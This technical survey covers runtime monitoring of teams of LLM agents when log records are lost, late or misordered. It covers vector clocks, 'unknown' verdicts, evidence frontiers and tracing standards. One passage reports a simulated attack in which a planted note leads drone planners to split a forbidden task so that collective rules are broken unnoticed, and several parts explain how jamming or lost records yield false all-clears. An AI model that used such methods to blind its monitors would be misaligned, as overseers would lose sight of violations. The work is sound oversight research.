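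In their model, each agent's condition becomes true at random and independently of the others. If each condition becomes true about once a second and stays true for a millisecond, and the real bound is 50 milliseconds, their formula implies that only about 5% of the combinations that happened-before allows for two agents are also possible according to the clocks. For 50 agents, almost none are, and the share rises steeply only when the real bound is between about 3.6 and 5.6 seconds. In that range, a small error in the assumed bound can greatly change how many reports are false.

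For a question about two events, such as b4 and c2, a generous bound seems best. Even with ε at 1 second, a gap of 3 seconds is enough to order them. The only drawback is that more pairs with smaller gaps remain "unknown".

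## Which verdicts survive missing records

Clock error leaves the order of two records in doubt, but the monitor at least holds both of them. Records can also be missing, and how much this matters depends on what exactly is lost:

- Lost link: the monitor holds the records of a send and its receipt, but nothing shows that they belong to the same message.
- Lost event record: the monitor lacks the record of an event, although it holds later records from the same agent.
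- Lost end: from some point on, an agent's records stop arriving.

### Lost links

Suppose all nine records of the example arrive, but the harness failed to log the identifier that connects b3, the sending of the pass, with c1, its receipt. The monitor can then reconstruct only part of the order, but nothing in that part is false.

The monitor's lattice still contains all the true cuts and paths, and may contain extra ones, because fewer orderings mean fewer constraints on both. If a property holds in none of the monitor's cuts, it holds in none of the true cuts, so "not possibly" remains sound. If every path in the monitor's lattice passes through a cut with the property, then every true path does too, and "definitely" remains sound.

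When records are missing, a verdict of "possibly" is unreliable, because the property may be true only in a cut that is inconsistent with the complete log. A verdict of "concurrent" is also unreliable, since two events may look unordered only because the record linking them is missing.

Without the link from b3 to c1, the Deployer's two events can fall anywhere among the other seven, which have a fixed order. Those seven events give eight stages, and the Deployer has three local states, so there are 24 consistent cuts instead of 14. The number of paths rises from 6 to 36.

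| Property | Cuts with the link | Cuts without it | Finding with the link | Finding without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure found and version 1 deployed | 2 | 2 | definitely | definitely |
| Passed, not yet deployed | 7 | 8 | definitely | possibly |
| Failure found, not yet deployed | 4 | 4 | possibly | possibly |
| Deployed with no pass on record | 0 | 4 | not possibly | possibly |

The four new cuts in the last row are (0,0,2), (1,0,2), (2,0,2) and (2,1,2). The number of concurrent pairs also rises, from 4 to 14. In the cut (0,0,2), the Deployer has put version 1 into service before the Coder has written it. A monitor that warns on every "possibly" result would give a false warning here. Cooper and Marzullo argue that such a result almost certainly indicates a bug, but their argument doesn't apply because the messages did prevent this state, even though the log doesn't show that.

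The verdict can depend on which link is missing. If the log instead lost the link from a2 to b1, there would be 36 cuts, but none in which version 1 is in service without a pass, so the monitor could still give its all-clear.

A lost link always removes information about order, unless other links imply the same ordering. Kwantes and Kleijn (2026) recall in *Cross-organisational Process Mining from Message Logs* the standard result that every partial order is the intersection of its linear extensions, the complete sequences that respect it. So if losing a link leaves two events unordered, some of these sequences put one event first and others put the other first.

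It is safer to leave out a lost link than to guess it. If the monitor matched c1 with the Tester's most recent send according to the timestamps, poorly synchronised clocks could lead it to pick b5, the failure notice. The log would then put the failure before the deployment, and the monitor would raise a false alarm about an ignored warning.

### What the stamps preserve

If the harness wrote a vector clock stamp into each record during the run, the monitor doesn't need the lost link. The stamp of c1, [2,3,1], shows that b3 happened before c1, so the number of cuts is 14 again.

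Stamps also preserve the order of surviving events when the records between them are lost. Without the records of b3 and c1, the log contains no message connecting the pass with the deployment, but the stamps of b2 and c2 still show that the pass came first.

A monitor can also use these stamps to detect missing records. The stamp of c2 is [2,3,2], so three Tester events happened before c2. A monitor that has only b1 and b2 can therefore infer that the record of the third Tester event is missing, but not what that event was.

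A monitor cannot detect from the log that b4 and b5, the only records of the failure, are missing. No surviving stamp counts more than three Tester events, so the log is the same as one from a run in which the Tester stopped after sending the pass. If b5 had survived, its stamp, [2,5,0], would have shown that b4 was missing.

In general, a monitor can detect a loss from the stamps exactly when a lost event is in the causal past of a surviving one, so a loss is undetectable when the surviving events form a consistent cut. Of the 511 ways to lose one or more of the nine records, only 13 are undetectable, one for each consistent cut other than the full log.

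This is less reassuring than it sounds, because losses are not spread evenly over these 511 cases. A harness that crashes or loses its connection typically loses the end of its log. A monitor then cannot learn anything from the stamps about what the agent did after its last delivered message.

### Alarms and all-clears without some of the events

Losing event records does more harm than losing links because it can make the monitor wrong about an agent's state. A monitor that ignores gaps raises a false alarm if it loses the record of the pass, and gives a false all-clear if it loses b4 and b5.

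Alarms remain sound for rules that certain events break merely by occurring, as long as the order of those events is known. Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, study patterns of this kind, in which a target event follows other events within a time window. Losing records can hide a match but never create one. They also give the probability of still detecting a match when each record is lost independently with probability p:

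(1 − p)^a × (1 − p^m₁) × (1 − p^m₂) × …

Here a is the number of irreplaceable events, and each m is the size of a group of events, only one of which is needed. The formula assumes that the groups do not overlap, that any combination of one event from each group works, and that the match cannot be detected any other way.

Detecting a deployment after a failure requires the record of c2 and at least one of the records of b4 and b5, either of which would reveal the failure. If a tenth of all records are lost, the probability of detection is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Without the failure notice, it would be 81%.

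Kekatos and colleagues tested the formula on network traffic from 21 receivers. At loss rates of 10, 30 and 50%, detection of a single-event rule fell to 90, 70 and 50%, and rules with time windows did about as well. The windows held dozens or hundreds of interchangeable events, so in practice only the loss of the target event mattered. The logs of LLM agents probably contain far fewer substitutes for a decisive record. Losses are also often not independent. For example, a single lost connection could remove both b4 and b5. In the experiments, losing consecutive records was sometimes worse than losing records at random.

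Putting records in the wrong order, by contrast, can create matches. All 21 receivers had started their clocks at zero. Merging the logs without correcting for this raised the share of target events that one rule seemed to explain from 11.64% to 91.59%, because an event on one continent could complete a pattern that had begun on another.

In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) distinguish lost records from swapped, altered and repeated ones, and ask which properties are immune to each kind of noise. For example, "the Tester found a failure at some point" is immune to swaps and repetition, but not to loss. A limit on total spending is not immune to repetition, so if a harness resends records after a network error, the monitor needs to recognise duplicates.

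### Keeping track of every possibility

Many rules also depend on something not having happened. For these, Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, propose a monitor that tracks every state the rule could be in and raises an alarm only if the rule is broken in all of them. This makes its alarms sound, a property the paper calls completeness.

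The rule "deploy only after a pass" has three states: waiting, passed and broken. Suppose the monitor holds b1 and c2 but has lost b2, b3 and c1. The stamp of c2 shows that two Tester events are missing before the deployment, and either could have been the pass. The state could therefore be "waiting" or "passed" before c2, and "broken" or "passed" after it, so the monitor raises no alarm. If only b3 is missing, the state is "passed" whatever b3 was, and the monitor can give an all-clear for this rule.

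The monitor's task is easier here because the number of missing records is known. If losses are silent, any number of events could have occurred before each record that arrives. For the rule "never deploy after a failure", the monitor could still raise an alarm if it had b4 and evidence that c2 came later, but it could never rule out a lost failure record. A team can reduce this problem by specifying which kinds of record can be lost. If the Tester's harness waits for confirmation that the monitor has stored each failure record before letting the Tester continue, the monitor can exclude unseen failures from its list, except for one whose record is awaiting confirmation.

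Kushwaha and colleagues simulated counted losses for 26 programming rules, such as not changing a collection while looping through it. They tested the monitor on short random sequences of events. When it had a 10% chance at each step of skipping a stretch of three events on average, it detected 60 to 95% of violations, depending on the rule. With a 30% chance and stretches of six events, it detected 15 to 71%. The method gives no false alarms, so its only errors are missed violations.

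The paper also describes the opposite monitor, which reports a violation whenever the rule is broken in at least one possible state. If this monitor reports none, the all-clear is sound. Running both monitors gives the three verdicts: an alarm if both report a violation, an all-clear if neither does, and "unknown" otherwise.

### Verdicts that stay correct as gaps close

A missing record may only be late, so a monitor should be able to give a verdict now without having to withdraw it later. The method in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* represents missing information as gaps in time. At first, one gap covers the whole run. Each arriving record splits a gap in two at the record's timestamp. The monitor removes a gap once it determines that nothing happened in it, which it can do from numbered records. If the Tester's second and third events have timestamps of 20 and 21 seconds,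 the Tester did nothing in between.

The times in the table below are invented and given in seconds after noon. The records arrive out of order. The other agents' records are complete.

| Record that arrives | "Deploy only after a pass" | "Never deploy after a failure" |
|---|---|---|
| c2, deployment, at 50 | unknown | unknown |
| b2, pass, at 20, Tester's no. 2 | kept | unknown |
| b3, pass sent, at 21, no. 3 | kept | unknown |
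| b1, version received, at 10, no. 1 | kept | unknown |
| b4, failure, at 40, no. 4 | kept | broken |

Before the last record arrives, the only relevant gap is from 21 to 50 seconds. Agents can also send "alive" messages, which contain the time and the number of their latest event. If the Tester had stopped after b3, an alive message sent 60 seconds after noon with the number 3 would close the gap, and the second rule would be "kept". If b4 and b5 were lost, the number would be 5, and the monitor could detect that the last two records were missing, which it could not do from the stamps.

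Once a verdict is true or false, replacing an "unknown" in the formula with "true" or "false" never changes it. This follows from how the method defines its operators. For example, "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown, and the other operators follow the same principle. The paper proves this for all formulas in its language. The proof assumes that no record is false, and the verdicts are only as accurate as the timestamps.

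This approach is sometimes more cautious than necessary. It marks "the missing event was a failure or it was not" as unknown, although the statement must be true. The paper shows that no monitor can avoid this for every formula in its language, because doing so would require solving an undecidable problem.

Crashes don't have to cause false verdicts either. If an agent's harness cannot determine after a restart whether it saved its latest event number, it can skip a number. This may leave a permanent gap, but it avoids giving two events the same number. A monitor that crashes can restart from an empty state or replay its saved messages in any order.

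*Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* uses a simpler method. Each monitor tracks the latest date up to which it has the full history, and judges the run up to that date. This assumes that every message eventually arrives. If b3 never arrived, the date would stay before b3, and the monitor would never use b4 and c2, which together prove a violation. The out-of-order method can report the violation without b3, but it takes more computation. Its 2019 prototype handled hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the rule.

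### Tracing standards and sampling

In the OpenTelemetry tracing standard, the spans for one request form a trace, and a span usually contains the ID of the parent span that started it. A span link can connect two spans when neither started the other. Datadog describes links as joining causally related spans within a trace or across traces. According to SigNoz's *Span Links*, the later span stores the link, so one span that processes a batch can point back to many requests.

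OpenTelemetry is also developing conventions for agents, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover steps such as creating an agent. Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.41 added a span for invoking a workflow. It also reports that the conventions had earlier moved away from separate events for each message because these flooded long conversations. A harness may therefore have to add its own records of sends and receipts. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and still had no official release by 21 August.

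Tracing software can drop links when a span has too many. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* requires the software to make the number of dropped links available for export, and Google Cloud stores this number with the span. If the number is above zero, the monitor can still rely on the verdicts "definitely" and "not possibly", provided it has all the events, but it shouldn't conclude that two events were concurrent. Zero means only that the limit removed no links, because the developer may never have created links for some of the messages.

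Links preserve less ordering information than vector stamps when event records are lost. If the span for b3 is missing, the link stored with c1 points to a span that the monitor doesn't hold, which reveals the gap. But the link doesn't show where b3 came in the Tester's sequence, so the monitor can't infer that the pass, b2, preceded the deployment. Adding the vector stamp to each span as an attribute would let the monitor infer this.

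Event records can go missing under heavy load. OpenTelemetry's batch processor for Go drops spans when its queue is full, unless the developer sets it to wait, according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev. Waiting keeps the records but can slow the agent down. The log may therefore be least complete during busy periods, when agents may also be most likely to conflict.

Many systems also discard records on purpose to save money. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods. Head sampling decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace, for instance by using trace identifiers to keep 5%. If it keeps whole traces, the monitor can judge each of them normally but learns nothing about the other 95%. Head sampling also can't guarantee that it will keep traces with errors. Tail sampling waits for most or all of a trace's spans and can keep every trace that contains an error. This is better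 for finding violations, but if the record of b4 is lost before it reaches the sampler, the trace appears error-free and the sampler may discard the whole trace.

Different sampling rates within one trace cause more trouble. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a system that keeps all spans from its frontend, 1 in 10 from its storage service and 1 in 1,000 from its cache, so only 1 in 1,000 traces is complete. If the Deployer's harness kept every record and the Tester's kept 1 in 10, nine out of ten deployments would have no pass on record even if every version had passed. A monitor that treated missing passes as violations would falsely flag all of those deployments.

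OpenTelemetry's newer sampling rules make such omissions predictable. Each trace identifier contains a random 56-bit number, and a component keeps its spans for that trace if the number is at least as high as the component's threshold. A monitor that has the Tester's threshold can therefore calculate whether a given trace should include the Tester's spans. If it shouldn't, the monitor can treat their absence as a known gap. But it may be simpler to keep every trace. OpenTelemetry suggests this for systems that produce tens of small traces per second or fewer, which probably includes many teams of agents. Larger teams could at least keep every test result and deployment.

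A lost end is harder to notice in a trace because tracing software normally exports a span only after the step has finished. If the Deployer's machine crashes during c2, version 1 may already be in service although no span for the deployment exists. OpenTelemetry is developing a metric for the number of spans that have started but not ended. If the last reading before an agent stops reporting is 1, it would show that a step was unfinished, but not which one. The crash can also prevent that reading from being sent. If a hook sent a separate record and waited for confirmation before the command ran, the record would at least show that the Deployer was about to deploy.

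## When a monitor has to answer "unknown"

If the Tester's records stop after b3, the Tester may have finished its work, or it may have found a failure whose record is late or lost. A monitor may find out which by waiting, but it may not have time if it must answer within seconds because the Deployer is about to act. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos and colleagues prove that a monitor with such a deadline must sometimes answer "unknown", and they work out what the agents must report for it to give a definite answer the rest of the time.

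Their model has a set of nodes (the agents with their harnesses) and one verifier (the monitor). Each node numbers its events and gives them timestamps that never decrease. An adversary can delay, reorder or drop any message to the monitor and can permanently cut off a node, but it cannot forge or alter a record. R is therefore still always a subset of T, but T here contains only the events that the harnesses recorded. If a harness failed to record a step, the monitor has no way to detect the omission in this model.

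### Violations that a few events can prove

The main results are about rules whose violations have finite "witness sets". A run breaks such a rule exactly when it contains at least one complete witness set. For "never deploy after a failure", b4 and c2 form a witness set if their timestamps put b4 first. Further events cannot remove a witness set from the run, so a violation stays a violation. Kekatos and colleagues list four common kinds:

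- Several different things all happen, such as agents between them collecting every part of a secret.
- At least a given number of agents do something within a time window.
- A total across agents exceeds a limit.
- Different agents carry out steps in a forbidden order.

If R contains a witness set, then T contains it too, so no missing record can make the alarm false. A missing record can make an all-clear false, because it may belong to a witness set that T contains and R does not. The monitor therefore needs some reason to believe that it holds every relevant record before it gives an all-clear.

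Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct even though the channel has altered the log. They prove that a verdict that is trustworthy under one alteration is trustworthy under any number. To check whether a rule's verdicts are trustworthy when records are lost, it is therefore enough to consider the loss of a single record from an arbitrary log, because losing several records is equivalent to losing them one at a time.

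"Deploy only after a pass" does not fit the definition as it stands, because a late record of a pass would cancel the apparent violation. The Tester's harness can change this by issuing a final report of the Tester's latest event number up to a given time. For example, it might report that the latest event up to one minute past noon was number 3. If the monitor holds all three records and none is a pass, then these records, the report and the record of a deployment at noon together prove the violation, provided the monitor knows of every agent that could have recorded a pass.

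### Why a deadline forces a third answer

Kekatos and colleagues ask whether a sound monitor can also have two other properties:

- Decisive: it never answers "unknown".
- Available: it answers by every deadline.

They prove that no monitor can be sound, decisive and available if the rule has a witness set that needs events from at least two agents. The proof constructs two runs that look the same to the monitor:

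1. Take a witness set W that contains no smaller witness set. One exists because witness sets are finite.
2. W includes events from at least two agents, so wherever the monitor sits, the record of at least one event w has to travel to it.
3. In the first run, every event in W happens and nothing else does, but the record of w does not arrive by the deadline. This run breaks the rule.
4. In the second run, every event in W except w happens. This run keeps the rule, since otherwise the remaining events would contain a smaller witness set.
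5. At the deadline, the monitor holds the same records in both runs, so it gives the same answer. An alarm would be false in the second run, and an all-clear would be false in the first.

If W consists of b4 and c2, and w is b4, the monitor has the record of the deployment and must decide whether the Tester had found a failure. The proof does not assume an attacker, because a slow network can also delay a record past the deadline.

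The result assumes that the rule depends on more than one agent's events, that the monitor has a deadline, and that messages are not certain to arrive within a known time. If a single agent's events are enough to decide the rule, a monitor can run alongside that agent and no records have to be sent. Without a deadline, a monitor can wait for late records. If every message were certain to arrive within a known time, a monitor that had received nothing by then could conclude that the agent had sent nothing. Knowing the maximum delay helps only partly when messages can also be lost. The monitor can then tell that an expected report is missing, but not what it would have contained, so it still has to answer "unknown".

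The three-way conflict resembles the CAP theorem, under which a database cannot stay both consistent and available when the network splits. Kekatos and colleagues say their result does not follow from the theorem, because in their setting a single verifier decides and the difficulty is that someone else controls its evidence.

A harness must either run or block a deployment command, so a team needs a policy for when the monitor answers "unknown", such as blocking only commands that are hard to undo. Blocking on "unknown" is compatible with soundness as long as the harness still logs the verdict as "unknown". If it recorded each blocked deployment as a violation, the log would contain false alarms.

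### Other reasons for more than two verdicts

Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for rules about sequences of events, describe infinite runs. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart adapted the logic to monitors that have seen only the beginning of a run, using three verdicts. A rule is true if every continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. For example, the rule "no deployment until the Tester records a pass" becomes false if a deployment comes first and true if a pass comes first. Until one of them happens, the verdict is "inconclusive".

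This monitor has every record so far and lacks only future ones. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* points out that the third value of this logic is therefore not enough when past records are missing too. Restricting an all-clear to a closed stretch of a run removes doubt about the future but not about missing records. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends the three-valued approach from sequences of events to a logic for concurrent systems.

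When there are several monitors, three values may not be enough. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, consider monitors that each start with part of the evidence and share it through a common memory. Any of them may crash, so none can safely wait for another. Each gives one opinion, and the opinions together must show whether the rule holds.

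One of their examples is the election of a leader. All participants that have announced a choice must name the same leader, and the leader must be one of them. Each monitor gives one of three opinions about the announcements it can see:

- Green: they all name the same leader, who is among those announcing.
- Orange: they all name the same leader, who has not announced anything yet.
- Red: they disagree.

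The rule holds exactly when there is at least one green opinion and no red one. Suppose agent 1 names agent 2. The rule does not hold, because agent 2 has not announced anything. It holds once agent 2 also names itself, and fails again if agent 3 then names itself. Fraigniaud and colleagues call the length of the longest such sequence, here three, the rule's alternation number. They prove that two opinions are not enough for this rule. More generally, for every k up to the number of monitors, some rule with alternation number k needs at least k opinions, and k + 1 opinions are enough for every rule with that alternation number.

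The full set of opinions always settles the question, so orange does not mean "unknown". In the proof by Kekatos and colleagues, the monitor holds identical records in both runs, so extra values could not settle anything.

Castañeda and Rodríguez note that the state of the monitored system must also not change while these monitors communicate. *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, extends the approach to LTL and shows that 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 values are enough for a formula with alternation number k. A team that runs a separate monitor in each harness should therefore not assume that a single "false" verdict is enough to raise an alarm.

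### Accounting for every record

Kekatos and colleagues combine four mechanisms to let a single monitor know when its evidence is complete.

Each harness numbers its agent's records consecutively and continues the numbering across restarts. A skipped number then reveals a missing record, as a gap in vector stamps does. If records arrive in order, the monitor has to store only one number per agent.

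Each harness regularly reports its highest record number so far and the current time, like the "alive" messages described earlier, so that the monitor can also detect the loss of an agent's last records. Because timestamps never run backwards, once the monitor has every record up to that number, it has the agent's complete history up to that time.

If an agent sends nothing during an interval, the monitor cannot distinguish an idle agent from one that completed a witness set, so it cannot soundly clear that interval. Each agent must therefore send at least one message per interval, and one is enough however many events the agent produces.

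The monitor can detect that reports have stopped only by measuring how long it has waited, so it needs its own clock. A heartbeat from the agent's machine cannot replace this clock, because whatever cuts off the reports also cuts off the heartbeat. Knowing that the agent is still running is not enough either, since its connection may be blocked. When a report is overdue by more than a set limit, the monitor marks the agent as unavailable. If the report was only slow, the monitor answers "unknown" unnecessarily but does not give a false verdict.

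Until that limit passes, a monitor might still treat a silent agent as idle. Kekatos and colleagues therefore date each all-clear to what they call the evidence frontier, the latest time for which every relevant agent's history is complete.

Suppose harnesses report every 30 seconds, the Tester finds the failure 40 seconds after noon, and the Deployer deploys version 1 at 50. Both the failure's record and the Tester's next report are lost. At 62 seconds, the monitor has the following evidence:

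| Agent | Latest report | Records held | Complete up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | number 2, at 60 seconds | 1 and 2 | 60 seconds |
| Tester | number 3, at 30 seconds | 1 to 3 | 30 seconds |
| Deployer | number 2, at 60 seconds | 1 and 2 | 60 seconds |

The monitor can correctly state that there was no violation in the first 30 seconds. A monitor that dated its verdict to the present would give a false all-clear, because the Tester's report is only two seconds late. If the record of b4 arrives, the monitor can raise the alarm at once, since an alarm doesn't have to wait for the frontier.

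The frontier lags behind the present by at most one reporting interval plus the longest delivery time when nothing fails, but it stops when an agent is cut off. The last all-clear remains true for the period it covers, but a reader who overlooks its date may think it describes the present. In a team of 1,000 agents, one silent agent would delay the verdict on every rule that depends on all of them. Rules about a few agents would be unaffected as long as those agents kept reporting.

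The proof that this protocol never gives a false all-clear assumes that the harnesses are honest and that their timestamps never run backwards.

### Tests on a simulated swarm

Kekatos and colleagues tested the protocol on a simulated reconnaissance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle, each with an LLM planner. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes the mission in detail. An attacker plants a note that tells the planners to divide a forbidden task among the vehicles. Each vehicle then collects one of four kinds of information about a protected site and stays within its own limits, but three violations still occur: the vehicles together assemble a complete profile of the site, they exceed a shared limit on radio transmissions, and one of them enters a restricted zone without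 authorisation.

The mission ran once without faults, once with one record dropped and once with one vehicle jammed, which makes nine violations in all.

| Monitoring | No fault | One record dropped | One vehicle jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on each vehicle | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 9 |
| Central monitor, best-effort delivery | 3 detected | 2 detected | 1 detected | 3 |
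| The protocol | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 unknown | 1 detected, 2 unknown | 0 |

The protocol and the ordinary central monitor each detected six violations. For the other three, the protocol answered "unknown", while the central monitor reported that all was well. The nine false all-clears in the first row follow from the set-up, because checks on a single vehicle cannot express a rule about the whole swarm, and the comparison counts the absence of an alarm as an all-clear.

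Removing one mechanism at a time showed that the mechanisms cover different faults. Without the check for gaps in the numbering, the protocol gave one false all-clear when a record was dropped and none when a vehicle was jammed. Without the monitor's own clock, it gave two false all-clears when a vehicle was jammed and none when a record was dropped.

Kekatos and colleagues counted only 24 bytes for a regular report, compared with 96 for an event record. In their test, leaving out the reports reduced traffic from 364 to 340 bytes per vehicle per interval, but the monitor then gave a false all-clear at 25 of 72 ticks, the regular moments at which it has to answer. When the vehicles sent the reports but only half of the records, the monitor answered "unknown" at all 69 ticks, so it gave no false all-clears but never detected the violation. For 1,000 agents, the reports would add up to 24 kilobytes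 per interval.

A shorter time limit for silence detects jamming sooner but wrongly marks more vehicles as silent. In the mission paper by Kekatos and colleagues, a limit of 2 seconds caused about 2.9 such errors per mission. A limit of 5 seconds caused about 0.5 and detected jamming after about 4 seconds. A limit of 10 seconds caused none but took about 9 seconds to detect jamming. An LLM agent may spend minutes on a single model call, so its harness should send the reports independently of the model. Otherwise the monitor would have to allow minutes of silence.

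These results show that the mechanisms work as designed, but not how often they would help in practice. For the table of nine violations and the removal tests, a deterministic Python program generated the mission's events and simulated the message delivery. Separate runs used LLM planners, real message brokers and a flight simulator. With the real brokers, the median time to a verdict was 3.7 milliseconds, or 42 milliseconds when the link dropped a tenth of the messages and resent them. The correct answers came from running the same rules on the complete log, so the experiments tested how the monitor handled evidence, not whether the rules were right.

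The argument for alarms also has a gap. Under the mission paper's definitions, two of the three violations, the complete profile and the restricted zone, occur only if no authorisation was given, so these rules do not have the simple witness sets described above. If the record of an authorisation were lost, the monitor would raise a false alarm, because the protocol changes doubtful all-clears to "unknown" but leaves alarms unchanged. The mission paper reports no false alarms when a harmless mission ran with the same faults, but those faults affected the vehicles' records, not the authorisation. As with "deploy only after a pass", the monitor should wait to raise the alarm until it has a report that accounts for everyone who could have given the authorisation.

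### Agents that join and leave

A monitor can report that a rule was kept only if it knows which agents there are. Suppose three reviewers each cover one part of the code, and every part needs a review before noon. The third reviewer sends nothing. In one run, it shut down early without reviewing its part and nobody took over, so the rule was broken. In another, it finished the review on time and then lost its connection, so the rule was kept. The monitor has the same records in both runs, so it has to answer "unknown".

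Even a perfect test of which agents are reachable could not distinguish the two runs, since the third reviewer is unreachable in both. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that agents must report joining and leaving in the same numbered sequence as their other events. In the first run, the monitor would then receive a departure record with the reviewer's final number and could establish that no review took place. In the second, it would receive no such record and would answer "unknown".

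The test on the swarm used a rule that every sector must be observed. A monitor that treated lasting silence as a departure gave 24 false all-clears. A monitor that assumed silent vehicles were still members gave no false all-clears, but it left 27 verdicts open even though the departure had already settled them. When departures were recorded, neither error occurred.

Teams of LLM agents change members far more often than fleets of drones do, because agents start sub-agents for single tasks. If the Tester starts a helper and the monitor never learns of it, the helper can find a failure without leaving a gap in the logs the monitor sees. Recording the start as one of the Tester's numbered events solves this. If that record is lost, the monitor will see a gap in the Tester's sequence or have fewer of the Tester's events than the number given in its next report.

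### Losing a log collector

Large systems often send records through intermediate collectors, each serving a group of agents. If a collector fails permanently, the records it has not forwarded may be lost. The conclusions the monitor can still draw depend on who numbered the records.

If the collector numbered the records, the loss can go undetected. Suppose it received records 1 to 5, forwarded 1 to 3 and then failed. Its successor starts a new sequence, so the monitor sees two sequences without gaps and can't tell that records 4 and 5 are missing. If the agents' harnesses assigned the numbers, the monitor can see the gap when the affected agent next reports. Until then, it can give a false all-clear if it dates its verdicts to the present. Dating them to the evidence frontier removes this risk too.

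Whether the monitor ever gets the lost records depends on when the agents delete their own copies. Kekatos and colleagues simulated the loss of a collector at six different times:

| Numbers assigned by | Verdicts dated to | Agents keep records until receipt by | Runs with a false all-clear | Ticks it lasted | Runs eventually decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| collector | present | collector | 6 of 6 | 22 | 0 of 6 |
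| collector | present | monitor | 6 of 6 | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| agents | present | collector | 6 of 6 | 7 | 0 of 6 |
| agents | present | monitor | 6 of 6 | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| agents | frontier | collector | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| agents | frontier | monitor | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

Using the frontier caused a mean lag of 4.3 ticks. When Kekatos and colleagues repeated three of these configurations with real message brokers and killed the collector's process, the frontier again prevented every false all-clear. The other two configurations gave a false all-clear in 4 to 6 of their 6 runs.

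In the group's earlier design, collectors assigned the numbers. That is safe if a crashed collector restarts with its stored records, but not if the records are destroyed. Having the agents assign the numbers instead takes no extra messages. The protocol still uses the order in which collectors receive records as a common sequence for checking rules, because the agents' separate numbering does not show the order of events across agents.

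A new collector has no record of what its predecessor received, so it marks the whole handover period as incomplete. Verdicts about that period stay "unknown" until the agents have resent their records. Agents can only do this if their copies survive, and short-lived sub-agents may no longer have theirs. A harness that deletes a sub-agent's sandbox when its task ends should first move the records elsewhere or wait until the monitor has confirmed them.

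## Communication that leaves no record

Numbered records and regular reports can reveal that a record went missing after a harness wrote it, but they can't reveal steps that no harness recorded. The steps most likely to go unrecorded are those in which one agent affects another without sending it a message. Vector clocks require a stamp to travel along every channel, and each such step violates that requirement.

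### From a telephone call to a shared database

Lamport described the problem in 1978. A person issues request A on one computer and then telephones a friend, who issues request B on another. Request B can get the lower timestamp because the system has no information about the call. No algorithm that uses only the system's own events can guarantee that A is ordered first.

Lamport gives two remedies. The caller can read out the timestamp of A, and the friend can ask the system to give B a later one. The call then carries a timestamp, but the users are responsible for the order. The second remedy is to use physical clocks that agree closely enough. An effect never gets an earlier timestamp than its cause as long as ε/(1 − κ) ≤ μ, where ε is the largest difference between two clocks, κ is the largest relative error in their speed, and μ is less than the shortest time in which any influence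 can travel between two processes. For ordinary quartz clocks κ is around one in a million, so the condition is essentially ε ≤ μ. Clocks within 50 milliseconds of each other are good enough for a telephone call, but perhaps not for two agents that share a fast file server.

Cheriton and Skeen (1993), in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, argued that such hidden channels are common. They were criticizing software that delivers messages to a group of processes in an order consistent with happened-before. In one example, two copies of a factory's control program share a database. One copy handles a request to start processing a batch, and the other handles a later request to stop. Each updates the database and then broadcasts the result. No message connects the two broadcasts, so another machine can receive "stop" before "start" and wrongly list the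 batch as still being processed.

The channel can also be a physical process. In another example, a furnace controller reports a fire, a separate monitor reports that the fire is out, and the controller reports a second fire. A third process receives "fire out" last and wrongly concludes that there is no fire. The fire connects the reports, but messaging software cannot timestamp it.

Cheriton and Skeen recommend putting version numbers on the data. If each lot's record has one, any recipient can sort the updates correctly, which they argue makes ordered delivery unnecessary. They concede that this can fail if someone passes on news of an update before it is final, but in their experience this hardly ever mattered because computers were so much faster than outside channels. That is less reassuring for LLM agents, because an agent can tell another agent about an edit several minutes before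 committing it. A monitor therefore needs both the version numbers and the messages.

Ken Birman, who had led the development of Isis, a system of the kind they criticised, replied in January 1994 with *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism*, in which he called their discussion "distorted and incomplete". dblp's *Operating Systems Review, Volume 28, 1994* lists two further replies in the same issue, by van Renesse and Cooper. According to MIT CSAIL's *Cheriton and Skeen* (2013), a reading group's summary of the debate, Birman argued that ordered delivery should be judged together with virtual synchrony, which coordinates message delivery with changes in a group's membership. He also argued that the network should spare programmers from working out which order they need, and that Cheriton and Skeen were wrong about the overhead. These are good arguments about how to build software,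 but even if all three are right, messaging software can't stamp information that passes through a database outside its control.

### Channels between LLM agents

Agents can affect one another in many ways that a message log omits. Some of these can produce a true link, which is a record that one agent received what another had produced. Others produce only a suspected link, which shows that the agent could have received it.

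| Channel | How information passes | What could record it | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared file | the Tester writes a result and the Deployer reads it | a file server that logs the version in every write and read | true |
| Git repository | one agent commits a change and another builds on it | the new commit, which names its parent commits | true for commits; reading alone requires a log of downloads |
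| Memory store | one agent saves a note and another's search returns it | the store, if it logs the identifier of each note it returns | true |
| Web page | one agent posts a comment and another opens the page | the reader's harness, by saving the address, time and text | suspected, unless the text could only have come from the first agent |
| Human user | a person reads one agent's answer and writes to another agent | both chat interfaces, by comparing texts | suspected; true if the person's message carries the answer's stamp |
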